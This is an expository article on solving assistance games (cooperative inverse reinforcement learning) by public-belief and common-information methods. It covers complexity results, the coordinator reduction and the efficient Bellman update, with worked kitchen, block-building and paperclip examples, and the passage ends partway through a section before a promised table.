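# Public belief methods for solving assistance games

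## Assistance games, shared information and the cost of solving them

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who work towards one goal, which only the person knows. Both receive the same reward, so their interests never conflict, and all of the difficulty comes from the assistant not knowing what the reward is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and many papers still call it by that title or its abbreviation, CIRL. They wanted to formalise value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique of inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, was not enough, because an assistant that learned that a person likes coffee in the morning, and adopted that goal as its own, would try to get coffee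 for itself. In an assistance game, the assistant's payoff is the person's reward, which it has to learn while it is already helping.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the model with a kitchen shared by a person and a helper. The person wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato. The helper does not know which meal the person wants, and the person cannot tell the helper. This restriction represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of one ingredient or nothing. Both score 1 if they produce the right meal and 0 otherwise.

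A person who wants soup can start with any of its three ingredients without affecting the cooking. The order matters to the helper, though, because bread and meat go into both meals and only a tomato shows that the person wants soup. So the person has a reason to start with the tomato, even though the rules include nothing about teaching.

The formal definition has eight parts.

| Part | Symbol | In the kitchen |
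|---|---|---|
| States | $S$ | What already stands on the counter |
| Human's actions | $A^H$ | Prepare bread, meat, tomato or nothing |
| Assistant's actions | $A^A$ | The same four |
| Transition rule | $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A)$ | Each new unit joins the others on the counter |
| Reward parameter | $\theta \in \Theta$ | Sandwich or soup |
| Prior | $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | An empty counter and, say, even odds on the two recipes |
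| Shared reward | $R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$ | 1 for the right meal, otherwise 0 |
| Discount | $\gamma$, between 0 and 1 | How much less a late meal is worth |

Play starts with a random draw of the initial state and θ from the prior. The human sees θ and the assistant does not. At every step both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other chose. (Some later papers have them take turns, with the human first.) A policy is a rule that turns what a player has seen into an action, and the human's policy may also use θ. The best pair of policies maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards:

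$$J(\pi^H,\pi^A)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^A_t;\theta)\Big]$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game in practice. The pair represents what the players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, but a real person and assistant usually haven't coordinated beforehand.

### One decision-maker and a belief

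Suppose, to begin with, that the person takes no notice of the helper and picks ingredients by a fixed rule, one that depends only on the recipe and on what is on the counter. From the helper's side the person is then part of the environment. The task becomes what Malik and colleagues and the wider planning literature call a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: one decision-maker acts step by step without seeing the full state. The hidden piece of the state here is the recipe. The decision-maker receives observations that depend on the state (in this case, the person's actions) and summarises them in a belief, which is a probability for each state that might be the true one. Bayes' rule updates it:

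$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\;b(\theta)$$

where $\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$ is the probability that a person with goal θ takes action $a^H$ in state $s$.

To put numbers in, say that the person reaches at random for any one of the units the recipe still needs. Someone making a sandwich then starts with bread with probability 2/3, and someone making soup does so with probability 1/4. The helper begins at even odds and sees bread. Its new belief in the sandwich is

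$$\frac{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac{8}{11}\approx 0.73 .$$

If the helper waits and the person adds meat next, the belief rises to 0.8. If the person adds a second piece of bread instead, it rises to 1, because the soup needs only one piece.

The helper only has to keep track of those two probabilities and the state of the counter. Garrido-Merchán (2026) sets out the classical theorem behind this in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning. The best achievable value depends on the history only through the belief, so a POMDP is an ordinary, fully observed decision problem whose states are beliefs. The difficulty is that there is a continuum of beliefs, even with two recipes.

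Solving a POMDP with a finite horizon, meaning a fixed number of steps, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on running time. A complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such a problem, and few people expect one. The known exact methods for POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case.

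*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) proved that helping is hard even when the only hidden thing is a goal that never changes. The assistant knows the person's policy exactly and sees everything except the goal, yet the problem is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has only one possible outcome. The proof encodes a logical formula as a helping task in which the person's hidden goal is one clause of the formula. The person and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false, the person by coin flips, and the assistant can earn the full reward on every goal only if the formula is true. Fern and colleagues call these constructed cases pathological, because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. The result makes it very unlikely that any single fast method solves all helping tasks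 exactly, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard everyday tasks are, such as helping in a kitchen.

### Two players who see different things

Once the person notices the helper, their choice of ingredient depends on how the helper will interpret it, and the helper's interpretation depends on how the person chooses. A modeller can therefore no longer treat the person as part of the environment. The general model for teams of this kind is the decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several players share one reward but receive separate observations.

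A player in a Dec-POMDP needs more than a belief about the world, because it must also predict the other player's action, which depends on what the other has seen. The other player has the same problem, so each needs beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on, and in general no finite summary can replace them. Garrido-Merchán gives a one-step example. A victim is behind one of two doors with equal probability. Two rescuers each get a private signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time, and each must enter a door. They score 10 if both find the victim and −10 if both enter the empty room. A planner who saw both signals could earn 6.0 on average. If the penalty for splitting up is 2 points, the rescuers do best to follow their own signals, for an average of 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals yields −0.4, and they do best to ignore them and both enter the same door, say the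 left, for an average of 0. Only the penalty differs between the two versions, so it determines whether the rescuers should use their signals.

Solving such a problem one player at a time can lead to a poor solution, as Mahajan and Mannan (2013) explain in *Decentralized stochastic control*. One player's optimisation problem is defined only once the other players' policies are fixed. The policy that earns the most against those fixed policies is a best response, and two players can keep best-responding to each other until neither can improve alone. But the pair of policies they reach may be arbitrarily worse than the best pair. For example, suppose two players earn 100 if both choose B, earn nothing if both choose A, and lose 10 if their choices differ. If both start at A, they stay there because neither gains by switching alone.

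Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that dates from 2000, showed that Dec-POMDPs with two or more players and a horizon shorter than the number of states are NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, where the solution itself may be exponentially long. This class is provably larger than the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, so no polynomial-time exact method exists for Dec-POMDPs, whereas one for POMDPs is merely unlikely. The worst-case running time for Dec-POMDPs is most probably doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. For example, with two players, two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 16,384 pairs of deterministic policies over three steps and more than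 four quintillion over five.

The hardness proof uses a game in which two players are given a grid and a set of tiles, with rules about which tiles may touch. The environment privately shows each player one square, and each names a tile for it. They lose a point if their two answers could not belong to the same legal tiling. Neither player can help the other once play begins, so to be safe for every pair of squares, they must both work out the same complete legal tiling beforehand. This is hard because a short problem description can specify an exponentially large grid.

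### What both players know, and know that they know

The kitchen is a Dec-POMDP, but a lopsided one. To say how, it helps to split up what the players know. Mahajan and Mannan write $I_t^i$ for everything available to player $i$ at time $t$ and define the common information as the part that every player has and will keep, with the rest as private (in their word, local) information:

$$C_t=\bigcap_{\tau\ge t}\bigcap_i I^i_\tau ,\qquad L^i_t=I^i_t\setminus C_t .$$

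In the kitchen example, the common information is the whole record of who prepared what. The human's private information is θ. The assistant has none, because the human has seen everything the assistant has seen.

A fact is not common knowledge just because everyone knows it. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) gives the standard definition, which also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the helper sees the tomato in a mirror while the person believes the helper's back is turned. Both know about the tomato, but the person does not know that the helper knows, and may waste a step on a second hint. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that anything all players receive before the start, such as a shared random seed, is common knowledge. Noisy observations can keep players from ever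 establishing common knowledge, even if everyone knows how noisy the observations are.

An assistance game assumes that the players have common knowledge of the states, the actions, the transitions and the form of the reward. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) defines this assumption for any Dec-POMDP as all players having the same knowledge of the problem, knowing that they do, and so on, and then drops it. The players are also assumed to know the prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) state this explicitly in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, and it lets the human compute the assistant's belief as well as the assistant can. The players also see the state and each other's actions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that earlier analyses assumed both players could fully observe the state.

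The remaining assumption is that both players have the same policies in mind, which is easier to miss because it is built into the use of Bayes' rule. The figure of 8/11 came from one guess about how people pick ingredients. If this person always starts with bread, whatever the recipe, seeing the bread leaves the helper's belief at 1/2. If the person starts with bread for a sandwich and with tomato for soup so that the helper can tell which it is, the belief should rise to 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write that the change in belief depends on the entire human policy, not only on the action the assistant saw. A public belief is a probability distribution over the hidden state and the players' private information, given the common information and the policies in use, so it is public only if both players have the same policies in mind. The eight parts of the definition don't guarantee this.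 *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) treats it as a separate modelling choice by recording, for each player, whose strategies that player is informed about.

### Size and people

Public belief methods recast a team problem as that of a single imagined planner who sees only the common information and chooses policies for everyone. Assistance games look like the best possible case for these methods, since the only private information is a single fixed θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this makes the planner's problem exponentially easier than a general Dec-POMDP. But it remains a POMDP, and ten years later Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe exact solutions as intractable in general.

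Assistance games can be hard to solve even without long horizons. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which, each round, the human sees a goal and acts, then the assistant sees the action and responds. With twenty possible goals and twenty actions on each side, there are already about $10^{52}$ pairs of policies. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee, over many rounds, more than $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best fixed pair would have obtained. The proof assumes that RP ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe and which means roughly that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast randomised algorithm. The limit holds even if a single planner picks both policies, and they also give algorithms that reach it. It is a worst-case result,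 so particular games may be much easier.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues distinguish this computational challenge from the coordination challenge of getting two separate learners to arrive at matching policies, and a method can meet one without meeting the other. Meeting both would be of considerable value. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant that solves the game has no incentive to deceive its user, because its payoff depends on what the user really wants and not on the feedback the user gives. It is uncertain whether planning on the public belief can solve assistance games of a useful size, and whether the assistant's policy from that solution still works with a real person, who has never seen the human policy that goes with it.

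## Reducing a team problem to one planner with the common information

The standard way to solve a POMDP is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. The planner finds the best final action for every possible belief, uses those values to find the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the start. Mahajan and Mannan work out what form this calculation would have to take to produce the policies of a whole team. Every player must be able to follow the calculation, so it can depend only on what all of them know. But if the players chose their actions from that alone, they couldn't use their private information. In the kitchen, the person would have to cook without using the recipe. The calculation therefore has to find a function for each player rather than a single action. The function gives the player an action for every piece of private information that the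 player might have.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, constructed such a calculation and proved that it finds the best policies for the team. They work in control theory and were thinking of sensor networks and power grids. Their paper appeared four years before assistance games were introduced.

### Partial history sharing

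Their theorem covers teams with what they call partial history sharing. At each step, a player has a new private observation, a private memory of some of its own past observations and actions, and access to a shared memory. After acting, each player follows a rule the team set in advance to move part of its private information into the shared memory, where it stays permanently. Many older models differ only in this rule. For instance, the players may share everything after a delay of several steps, or share their actions and keep their observations private. Nayyar and colleagues also extend the model to include observations that all players receive at once.

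With that extension, an assistance game fits: the players share the state of the world and their actions, and only θ stays private.

### The coordinator

The proof replaces the team's decisions with those of an imagined planner, the coordinator, who reads the shared memory but sees nobody's private information. At each step, the coordinator gives every player a prescription, which is a map from that player's private information to an action. Each player then looks up their action and takes it. A prescription for the person in the kitchen might be "prepare bread if you want a sandwich, and a tomato if you want soup". The coordinator doesn't know which meal the person wants. The assistant has no private information, so its prescription is a single action.

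The next stage of the proof is to show that the coordinator faces a POMDP.

| Part of the POMDP | For a team in general | For an assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The state of the world and everyone's private information | θ (the rest of the state is public) |
| Action | One prescription for each player | A map from goals to human actions, and one assistant action |
| Observation | Whatever the players add to the shared memory | The two actions and the new state of the world |
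| Reward | The team's reward | The shared reward |

In a POMDP, the probabilities of what happens next must depend only on the current state and action. The planner's problem meets this condition because the private information and the prescriptions determine everyone's actions, and these actions and the state of the world determine the probability of each next state. The sharing rule then determines what becomes public.

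The coordinator can therefore summarise the whole history in a belief, as in any POMDP. This is the public belief. If $X_t$ is the state of the world, $P_t$ all the private information, $C_t$ the common information and $\Gamma_t$ the set of prescriptions at time $t$, it is

$$\Pi_t(x,p)=\Pr\big(X_t=x,\;P_t=p \,\big|\, C_t,\;\Gamma_1,\dots,\Gamma_{t-1}\big).$$

Nayyar and colleagues minimise costs, but with rewards instead, the dynamic program is

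$$V_t(\pi)=\max_{\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_t+V_{t+1}(\pi')\,\big|\,\Pi_t=\pi,\;\Gamma_t=\Gamma\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is the public belief after the players have acted and shared what they share, and the value after the last step is zero. It has the same form as the program for a single decision-maker, except that the maximum runs over functions.

The coordinator can achieve exactly what the team can. Given the content of the shared memory, each player's policy is a map from private information to an action. Such a map is a prescription, so the coordinator can reproduce the behaviour of any set of team policies by handing out the corresponding maps. Conversely, the coordinator uses only what every player knows, so the players can do its calculations themselves. If the two versions meet the same random events, they go through the same observations, actions and rewards, so their expected rewards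 are equal. The coordinator's best strategy therefore gives the players an optimal set of policies, in which each player needs only its private information and the public belief. Nobody has to build the coordinator, which Mahajan and Mannan describe as a fiction that makes the method easier to understand.

### A building game with two goals

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a block-building task as their running example, and a simplified version can be solved by hand. A person and then an assistant each add one block to a stack of two. The person wants structure X with probability 0.3 or structure L with probability 0.7, and both players know these odds. The person can put their block at the side of the stack (action 1) or on top (action 2). X needs both new blocks at the side, so it is possible only after action 1. L needs one at the side and one on top, so it is possible after either action.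 The assistant sees where the person's block went and finishes one structure. Both players score 1 if it is the structure the person wanted and 0 otherwise.

The calculation starts with the assistant's move. Let $b$ be the public belief in X when the assistant moves. After action 1 the assistant can finish either structure, so it should finish the more likely one, which is worth $\max(b,\,1-b)$. After action 2 only L is possible, which is worth $1-b$.

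At the first step, the coordinator chooses a prescription for the person. There are two goals and two actions, so there are four.

| Prescription for the human | Belief in X after action 1 | Belief in X after action 2 | What the assistant should build | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X plays 1, L plays 1 | 0.3 | (never occurs) | L | 0.7 |
| X plays 1, L plays 2 | 1 | 0 | X after action 1, L after action 2 | 1.0 |
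| X plays 2, L plays 1 | 0 | 1 | L after action 1; nothing scores after action 2 | 0.7 |
| X plays 2, L plays 2 | (never occurs) | 0.3 | L | 0.7 |

For "X plays 1, L plays 2", action 1 occurs with probability 0.3 and leads to $b=1$, and action 2 occurs with probability 0.7 and leads to $b=0$. Both outcomes are worth 1, so the value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.0. The prescription "X plays 2, L plays 1" also reveals the goal, but a person who wants X then plays action 2, which makes X impossible, so the value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The other two prescriptions reveal nothing, and the assistant does best by always building L.

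People who want L score 1 under all four prescriptions, so the improvement from 0.7 to 1.0 goes entirely to people who want X. Compared with the first row of the table, the improvement comes from changing what people do when they want L. If they play 2, action 1 can signal that a person wants X. A planner who considered each goal separately would have no reason to make this change, because the two actions are equally good for someone who wants L.

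The belief update has the same dependence on the other goal. When prescriptions leave nothing to chance, Bayes' rule becomes

$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\;\mathbf{1}\big[\Gamma^H(\theta)=a^H\big]\;b(\theta),$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the prescription $\Gamma^H$ assigns the observed action to goal θ and 0 if it does not. The assistant rules out every goal under which the person would have acted differently, and rescales the rest. If people who want X play 1, seeing action 1 leaves the belief in X at 0.3 when people who want L would also have played 1, and raises it to 1 when they would have played 2. As in the kitchen, the assistant has to know the whole prescription, including the part for a goal that the person doesn't have. With a single decision-maker this complication doesn't arise, because the belief update depends only on the action taken and the observation that followed.

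### Two older approaches

Nayyar and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones. One is the person-by-person approach, which improves one player's policy at a time and can stop at a poor pair of policies. In the building game, it can stop with the human always playing 2 and the assistant always building L, for an average of 0.7, because neither player can improve the average by changing only their own policy. The coordinator avoids this by evaluating each human prescription together with the assistant's best reply to it.

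The person-by-person approach can also prove facts about the form of good policies. If some simple form is best for one player whatever the others do, the team loses nothing by adopting it. But this argument can't establish the main result of Nayyar and colleagues. Suppose the person in the kitchen chooses the next ingredient partly by the order in which the earlier ones arrived. To predict the person's choice, the assistant then has to remember the order too, even if it doesn't matter to the recipe. The players can therefore rely on the public belief and ignore the rest of the history only if they all do so together.

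Mahajan and Mannan recommend combining the person-by-person and common-information methods, and show why with an example of two devices that send packets over one channel. Each device can store one packet. A transmission fails if both devices send at once or if other traffic is using the channel. Each device has a private record of its own past packets, which grows without end. If packets arrive at the two devices independently, a person-by-person argument shows that the only part of this record that matters is whether the device holds a packet now. A device with no packet has nothing to send, so the coordinator only has to decide whether each device may send if it has one, which gives four options at each step.

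The other older method is the designer's approach. The designer is also a single planner but never sees the shared memory while the system runs, so it must choose complete policies that cover everything the memory might contain. The coordinator can plan separately for each possible content. Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-step problem in which two players both see a common bit, each also sees a private bit, and each picks one of two actions. A complete policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each player has 16 policies and the team has 256 pairs. Once the common bit is known, a player needs only a map from the private bit to an action. Each player has four such maps, so the coordinator compares 16 pairs for each value of the common bit, or 32 in total. If the common observation had ten possible values instead of two, the coordinator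 would compare 160 pairs and the designer about a trillion.

### What the reduction costs

The coordinator's problem has one decision-maker, but far more actions than the original. Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019), in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, give the number of joint prescriptions at each step as

$$\prod_{i}\,|A^i|^{|P^i|},$$

where $|A^i|$ is the number of actions available to player $i$ and $|P^i|$ is the number of different things that player might privately know. The private information is in the exponent. In an example by Garrido-Merchán, three players with four actions and eight possible private observations each have about $2.8\times10^{14}$ joint prescriptions for a single step. It gets worse if players accumulate private observations. Someone who remembers ten yes-or-no observations could have any of 1,024 private histories,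 so even with two actions there are $2^{1024}$ prescriptions for that player alone.

Assistance games avoid the second problem, because θ is the only private information and it doesn't grow. In the kitchen there are $4^2=16$ prescriptions for the person and four actions for the assistant, so there are 64 combinations at each step. But the number of prescriptions still grows exponentially with the number of goals. With twenty goals and twenty human actions, as in the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied, there are about $10^{26}$ prescriptions. That is far fewer than the $10^{52}$ pairs of complete policies, but still far too many to try one by one.

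For teams in general, a cleverer reduction probably can't avoid this growth. Garrido-Merchán points out that a fast way to turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of modest size would imply that their complexity classes, NEXP and PSPACE, are the same, which few people expect. This doesn't rule out shortcuts for assistance games, whose private information is limited.

The reduction also helps less when the players share less information. If they share none during play, the coordinator never observes anything, and the public belief becomes a probability distribution over the state of the world and all the players' private histories. Researchers call this the occupancy state. For the two rescuers from the previous section, it has eight entries once the signals have arrived, one for each combination of a door and two signals. The entry for a victim on the left and two signals pointing left is 0.5 ×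 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. Since the coordinator observes nothing, the occupancy state changes predictably, and the plan is a fixed sequence of prescriptions.

Dynamic programming has to find a good prescription for every public belief in a continuum. Zhang and colleagues plan only for the belief that the team has reached. Their method runs many random simulations forward from that belief and builds a search tree, favouring prescriptions that have done well or that it has seldom tried. They proved that the estimated values converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows, if the search starts from the correct belief. They tested the method on two defenders of a small computer network, each of whom privately knew their own last action and latest alert. The defenders did better as the number of simulations rose. But the tree needs a branch for each joint prescription, and this problem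 had only 256. Planning online avoids planning for every belief but doesn't reduce the number of prescriptions. Zhang and colleagues write that tree search scales poorly when teams have many joint actions and observations.

### What the players must settle beforehand

The theorem is exact, but only under conditions that cover the players as well as the problem:

- The shared memory never loses anything. If it did, the players could no longer update the public belief from one step to the next, and players who compress the common information generally get only an approximation.
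- The players set the rules for what to share and what to remember before the start, and what goes into a private memory doesn't depend on the shared memory. Otherwise the hidden state would have to include the entire shared record, and it would grow at every step.
- All players start from the same prior and the same model of how the world works, so that they compute the same public belief.
- The players agree on their policies in advance, or each computes them by a procedure that is certain to give the same answer.
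- If several sets of policies are equally good, all players choose the same one.
- Everyone follows their prescription, and the others can count on it.

Zhang and colleagues meet the conditions about identical computation by giving every player's random number generator the same seed. Each player builds its own search tree, and the trees match because the random draws do. The players don't need to communicate during planning, but they must agree on the seed beforehand. This is easy for copies of one program, but a person has no seed to share with an assistant and probably hasn't computed a policy at all.

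The condition on ties is easy to overlook because ties make no difference to the coordinator, which can use any optimal strategy. The theorem gives the value of such a strategy, but separate players also need to agree on which one to follow. In one version of the two-device problem, Mahajan and Mannan found that neither device should send for two steps after the channel was last seen busy, and that otherwise the device more likely to have a packet should be allowed to send. If they are equally likely to have one, letting either send is optimal. But if each device solves the problem alone and settles the tie in its own favour, their packets can collide, and if each settles it in favour of the other, neither sends. Garrido-Merchán concludes that treating a team as a single decision-maker is exact if a central controller issues the actions. If the players act separately, they generally also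 need a shared rule for breaking ties or a shared random seed.

Suppose we change the building game so that X stays reachable after action 2 as well. Then "X plays 1, L plays 2" and "X plays 2, L plays 1" tie at 1.0. If the human follows one and the assistant expects the other, the assistant always builds the wrong structure and they score 0. The assistant would have scored 0.7 by ignoring the human and always building L. In the original game, playing 2 makes X impossible, so only one pair of policies earns 1.0. A human and an assistant who both solve that game will therefore agree without having arranged anything. But a human who hasn't solved it may follow a different prescription, and the two can then misread each other.

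## Solving assistance games exactly with the assistant's belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the coordinator to assistance games in the 2016 paper that introduced these games. They proved that the coordinator's POMDP needs only $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ states, one for each combination of a world state and a goal, because θ is the only private information.

In the kitchen with the sandwich and the soup, the counter has 14 states in which at least one of the meals is finished or still possible. If all the ruined counters count as one more state, the POMDP has only 15 × 2 = 30 states, however long the cooking lasts.

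A corollary describes the policies. An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the belief, so some optimal pair has the form

$$a^H=\pi^H(s,b,\theta),\qquad a^A=\pi^A(s,b),$$

where $s$ is the current state and $b$ is the assistant's belief about θ. Both players can forget how they got there. With two recipes, $b$ is a single probability, while five steps of cooking can produce about a million different records of who prepared what. The human does have to keep track of the assistant's belief as well as their own goal.

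### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate an optimal pair with a game that can be solved by hand. A paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person moves first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant sees this and makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, which ends the game.

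The reward is linear in θ, so the assistant needs only the mean of its belief, $m$. Ninety staples are worth $90(1-m)$, ninety paperclips are worth $90m$, and 50 of each are worth 50 whatever $m$ is. The assistant should therefore make staples if $m$ is below 4/9, paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose the person is an expert who makes whatever is worth most on their own turn. Such a person is a literal human, one who acts directly for the goal and ignores what the assistant will infer. They make two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 1/2, all three choices are worth the same. After seeing two staples, the assistant infers that θ lies between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4, so it makes 90 staples. The team makes 92 of the item the person prefers, which is worth 3/4 on average, for an expected value of 92 × 3/4 = 69.

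This works badly for someone who is almost indifferent. At θ = 0.49 the assistant's 90 staples are worth 45.9, and 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the assistant answers "one of each" with 50 of each, the person is really choosing between three totals:

| Person makes | Assistant makes | Total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | $51$ |
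| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

One of each is best when neither $92(1-\theta)$ nor $92\theta$ exceeds 51, which means

$$\tfrac{41}{92}\le\theta\le\tfrac{51}{92},$$

or roughly from 0.446 to 0.554. At θ = 0.49, the person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the assistant's. They have become a pedagogic human, who also chooses actions for what they tell the assistant. The assistant's replies are still its best ones, since the mean of θ after "one of each" is 1/2. The expected value is

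$$\int_0^{41/92}\!92(1-\theta)\,d\theta+\tfrac{10}{92}\cdot 51+\int_{51/92}^{1}\!92\,\theta\,d\theta\;\approx\;31.86+5.54+31.86\;\approx\;69.27 .$$

The improvement over 69 is small because only 11 per cent of people change what they do. It is enough to prove that expert behaviour isn't always part of an optimal pair, but it is weak evidence of how much teaching helps in general.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which teaching made a much larger difference. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half, and the robot then moved on its own, using what it had inferred about which areas were valuable. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teaching demonstration visited both good areas. Over 500 random reward functions with three parameters, teaching cut the robot's average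 loss, compared with knowing the true reward, from 11.3 to 0.2. With ten parameters, the loss fell from 16.1 to 4.3. The simulated teacher knew how the robot drew its inferences, which a real person might not.

### An optimal pair is not an agreement

The paperclip game has other pairs of policies that neither player can improve alone. Suppose that two staples mean "make 50 of each" and one of each means "make 90 staples". If the person adjusts the thresholds to suit this code, the players earn about 69.03, slightly more than the expert's 69. But if the person uses the best code and the assistant uses this one, they earn about 59.8.

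In this game the rewards at least favour the natural code. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes a game where they don't. The person demonstrates a task in a place without lava, and the assistant then works in a place that has some. The person may like or dislike lava, but either way the same two demonstration routes are equally good. In an optimal pair, one route means that lava is good and the other means that it is bad. Swapping the meanings gives another optimal pair, and an assistant that expects the wrong one will do the opposite of what the person wants.

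In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) give an example with two buttons, where a person could press the blue button to ask for either the blue object or the red one. They expect people to settle on the more obvious pairing, and suggest that designers account for this tendency. The tendency doesn't help in the lava example, because neither route is the obvious way to show a dislike of lava.

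Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to program a person to follow the computed policy, but suggest that it might still help to train people as teachers. They do not explain how two independent players would arrive at a matching pair of policies.

### Why the reduced problem was still too large

The coordinator still has $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^A|$ actions. In a kitchen even smaller than the one above, with two ingredients, each player can prepare either ingredient or do nothing, so each has three actions. With two recipes, the coordinator has 3² × 3 = 27 actions. Each further recipe triples the number, so with six recipes there are 2,187.

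Exact planning makes this much worse. The standard algorithm, value iteration, builds conditional plans, each made up of an action to take now and, for each possible observation, a plan to follow next. In this kitchen the coordinator observes one of three human actions at each step. If the coordinator has $N$ actions, there are $N$ plans for the last step and $N\times N^3$ for the last two. That is about 530,000 two-step plans with two recipes, 43 million with three and 3.5 billion with four, before the algorithm discards the useless ones.

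### Working out the human's action inside the plan

Malik and colleagues found in 2018 that the coordinator doesn't need to search through the human's prescriptions. Their method changes the Bellman update, the step in dynamic programming that computes values at one time step from those at the next.

Let $\sigma=(a^A,\nu)$ be a conditional plan for the assistant alone. The assistant takes action $a^A$ now and, if the human does $a^H$, follows the plan $\nu(a^H)$ from the next step. Let $\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$ be the expected reward from this plan if the state is $s$ and the person's goal is θ. The planner works backwards, so it already has these values for all the later plans. It can therefore compute what each human action is worth to a person with goal θ:

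$$Q_\sigma(s,a^H;\theta)=R(s,a^H,a^A;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^A)\;\alpha_{\nu(a^H)}(s',\theta).$$

This is the Q-value of the action. A rational person takes the action with the highest one, so the modified update is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=\max_{a^H}Q_\sigma(s,a^H;\theta).$$

Malik and colleagues write it for rewards that depend only on the state. The version here follows Hadfield-Menell's thesis in putting the reward inside the maximum, so it also covers games where the reward depends on the human's action.

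The update doesn't use the assistant's belief, because the person has nothing to infer. The person knows θ, and the plan specifies how the assistant will respond to each action. The assistant uses its belief $b$ only to choose among plans, by comparing the averages $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$.

To see why this loses nothing, hold the assistant's plan fixed and look for the best prescription Γ for the human. The reward for a person with goal θ then depends only on that person's own action. What people with other goals would have done no longer matters, because the assistant's replies can't change. So the planner can maximise for each goal separately:

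$$\max_{\Gamma}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q_\sigma\big(s,\Gamma(\theta);\theta\big)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_{a^H}Q_\sigma(s,a^H;\theta).$$

The left side ranges over $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ prescriptions, while the right side requires only $|A^H|\cdot|\Theta|$ evaluations. With twenty goals and twenty human actions, that is 400 instead of about $10^{26}$. The planner still finds an optimal pair, because it matches every assistant plan that could be optimal with the best human response to it.

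In the building game from the previous section, a planner who looked at each goal separately had no reason to make people who want L play action 2. Here the planner can look at each goal separately because the assistant's plan is fixed first. If the plan is to finish X after action 1 and L after action 2, a person who wants L scores 0 with action 1 and 1 with action 2, so they choose action 2. A person who wants X chooses action 1, and the plan scores 1.0. The assistant's other three plans score 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. The goals still depend on each other, but now through the choice between the assistant's plans.

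The coordinator's action set shrinks from $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^A|$ to $|A^A|$, which reduces the time and memory for each step of value iteration by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

### Waiting as a signal

Malik and colleagues used the update to work out how an optimal person and assistant act in the kitchen with bread, meat and tomatoes. The assistant begins with meat, which both the soup and the sandwich need. A person who wants soup prepares a tomato at the same time. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing, even though the sandwich also needs bread.

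The reason becomes clear if the players have only two steps and so can prepare at most four units. The sandwich takes three units and the soup four. The table shows what is still possible in the second step, after the assistant has prepared meat.

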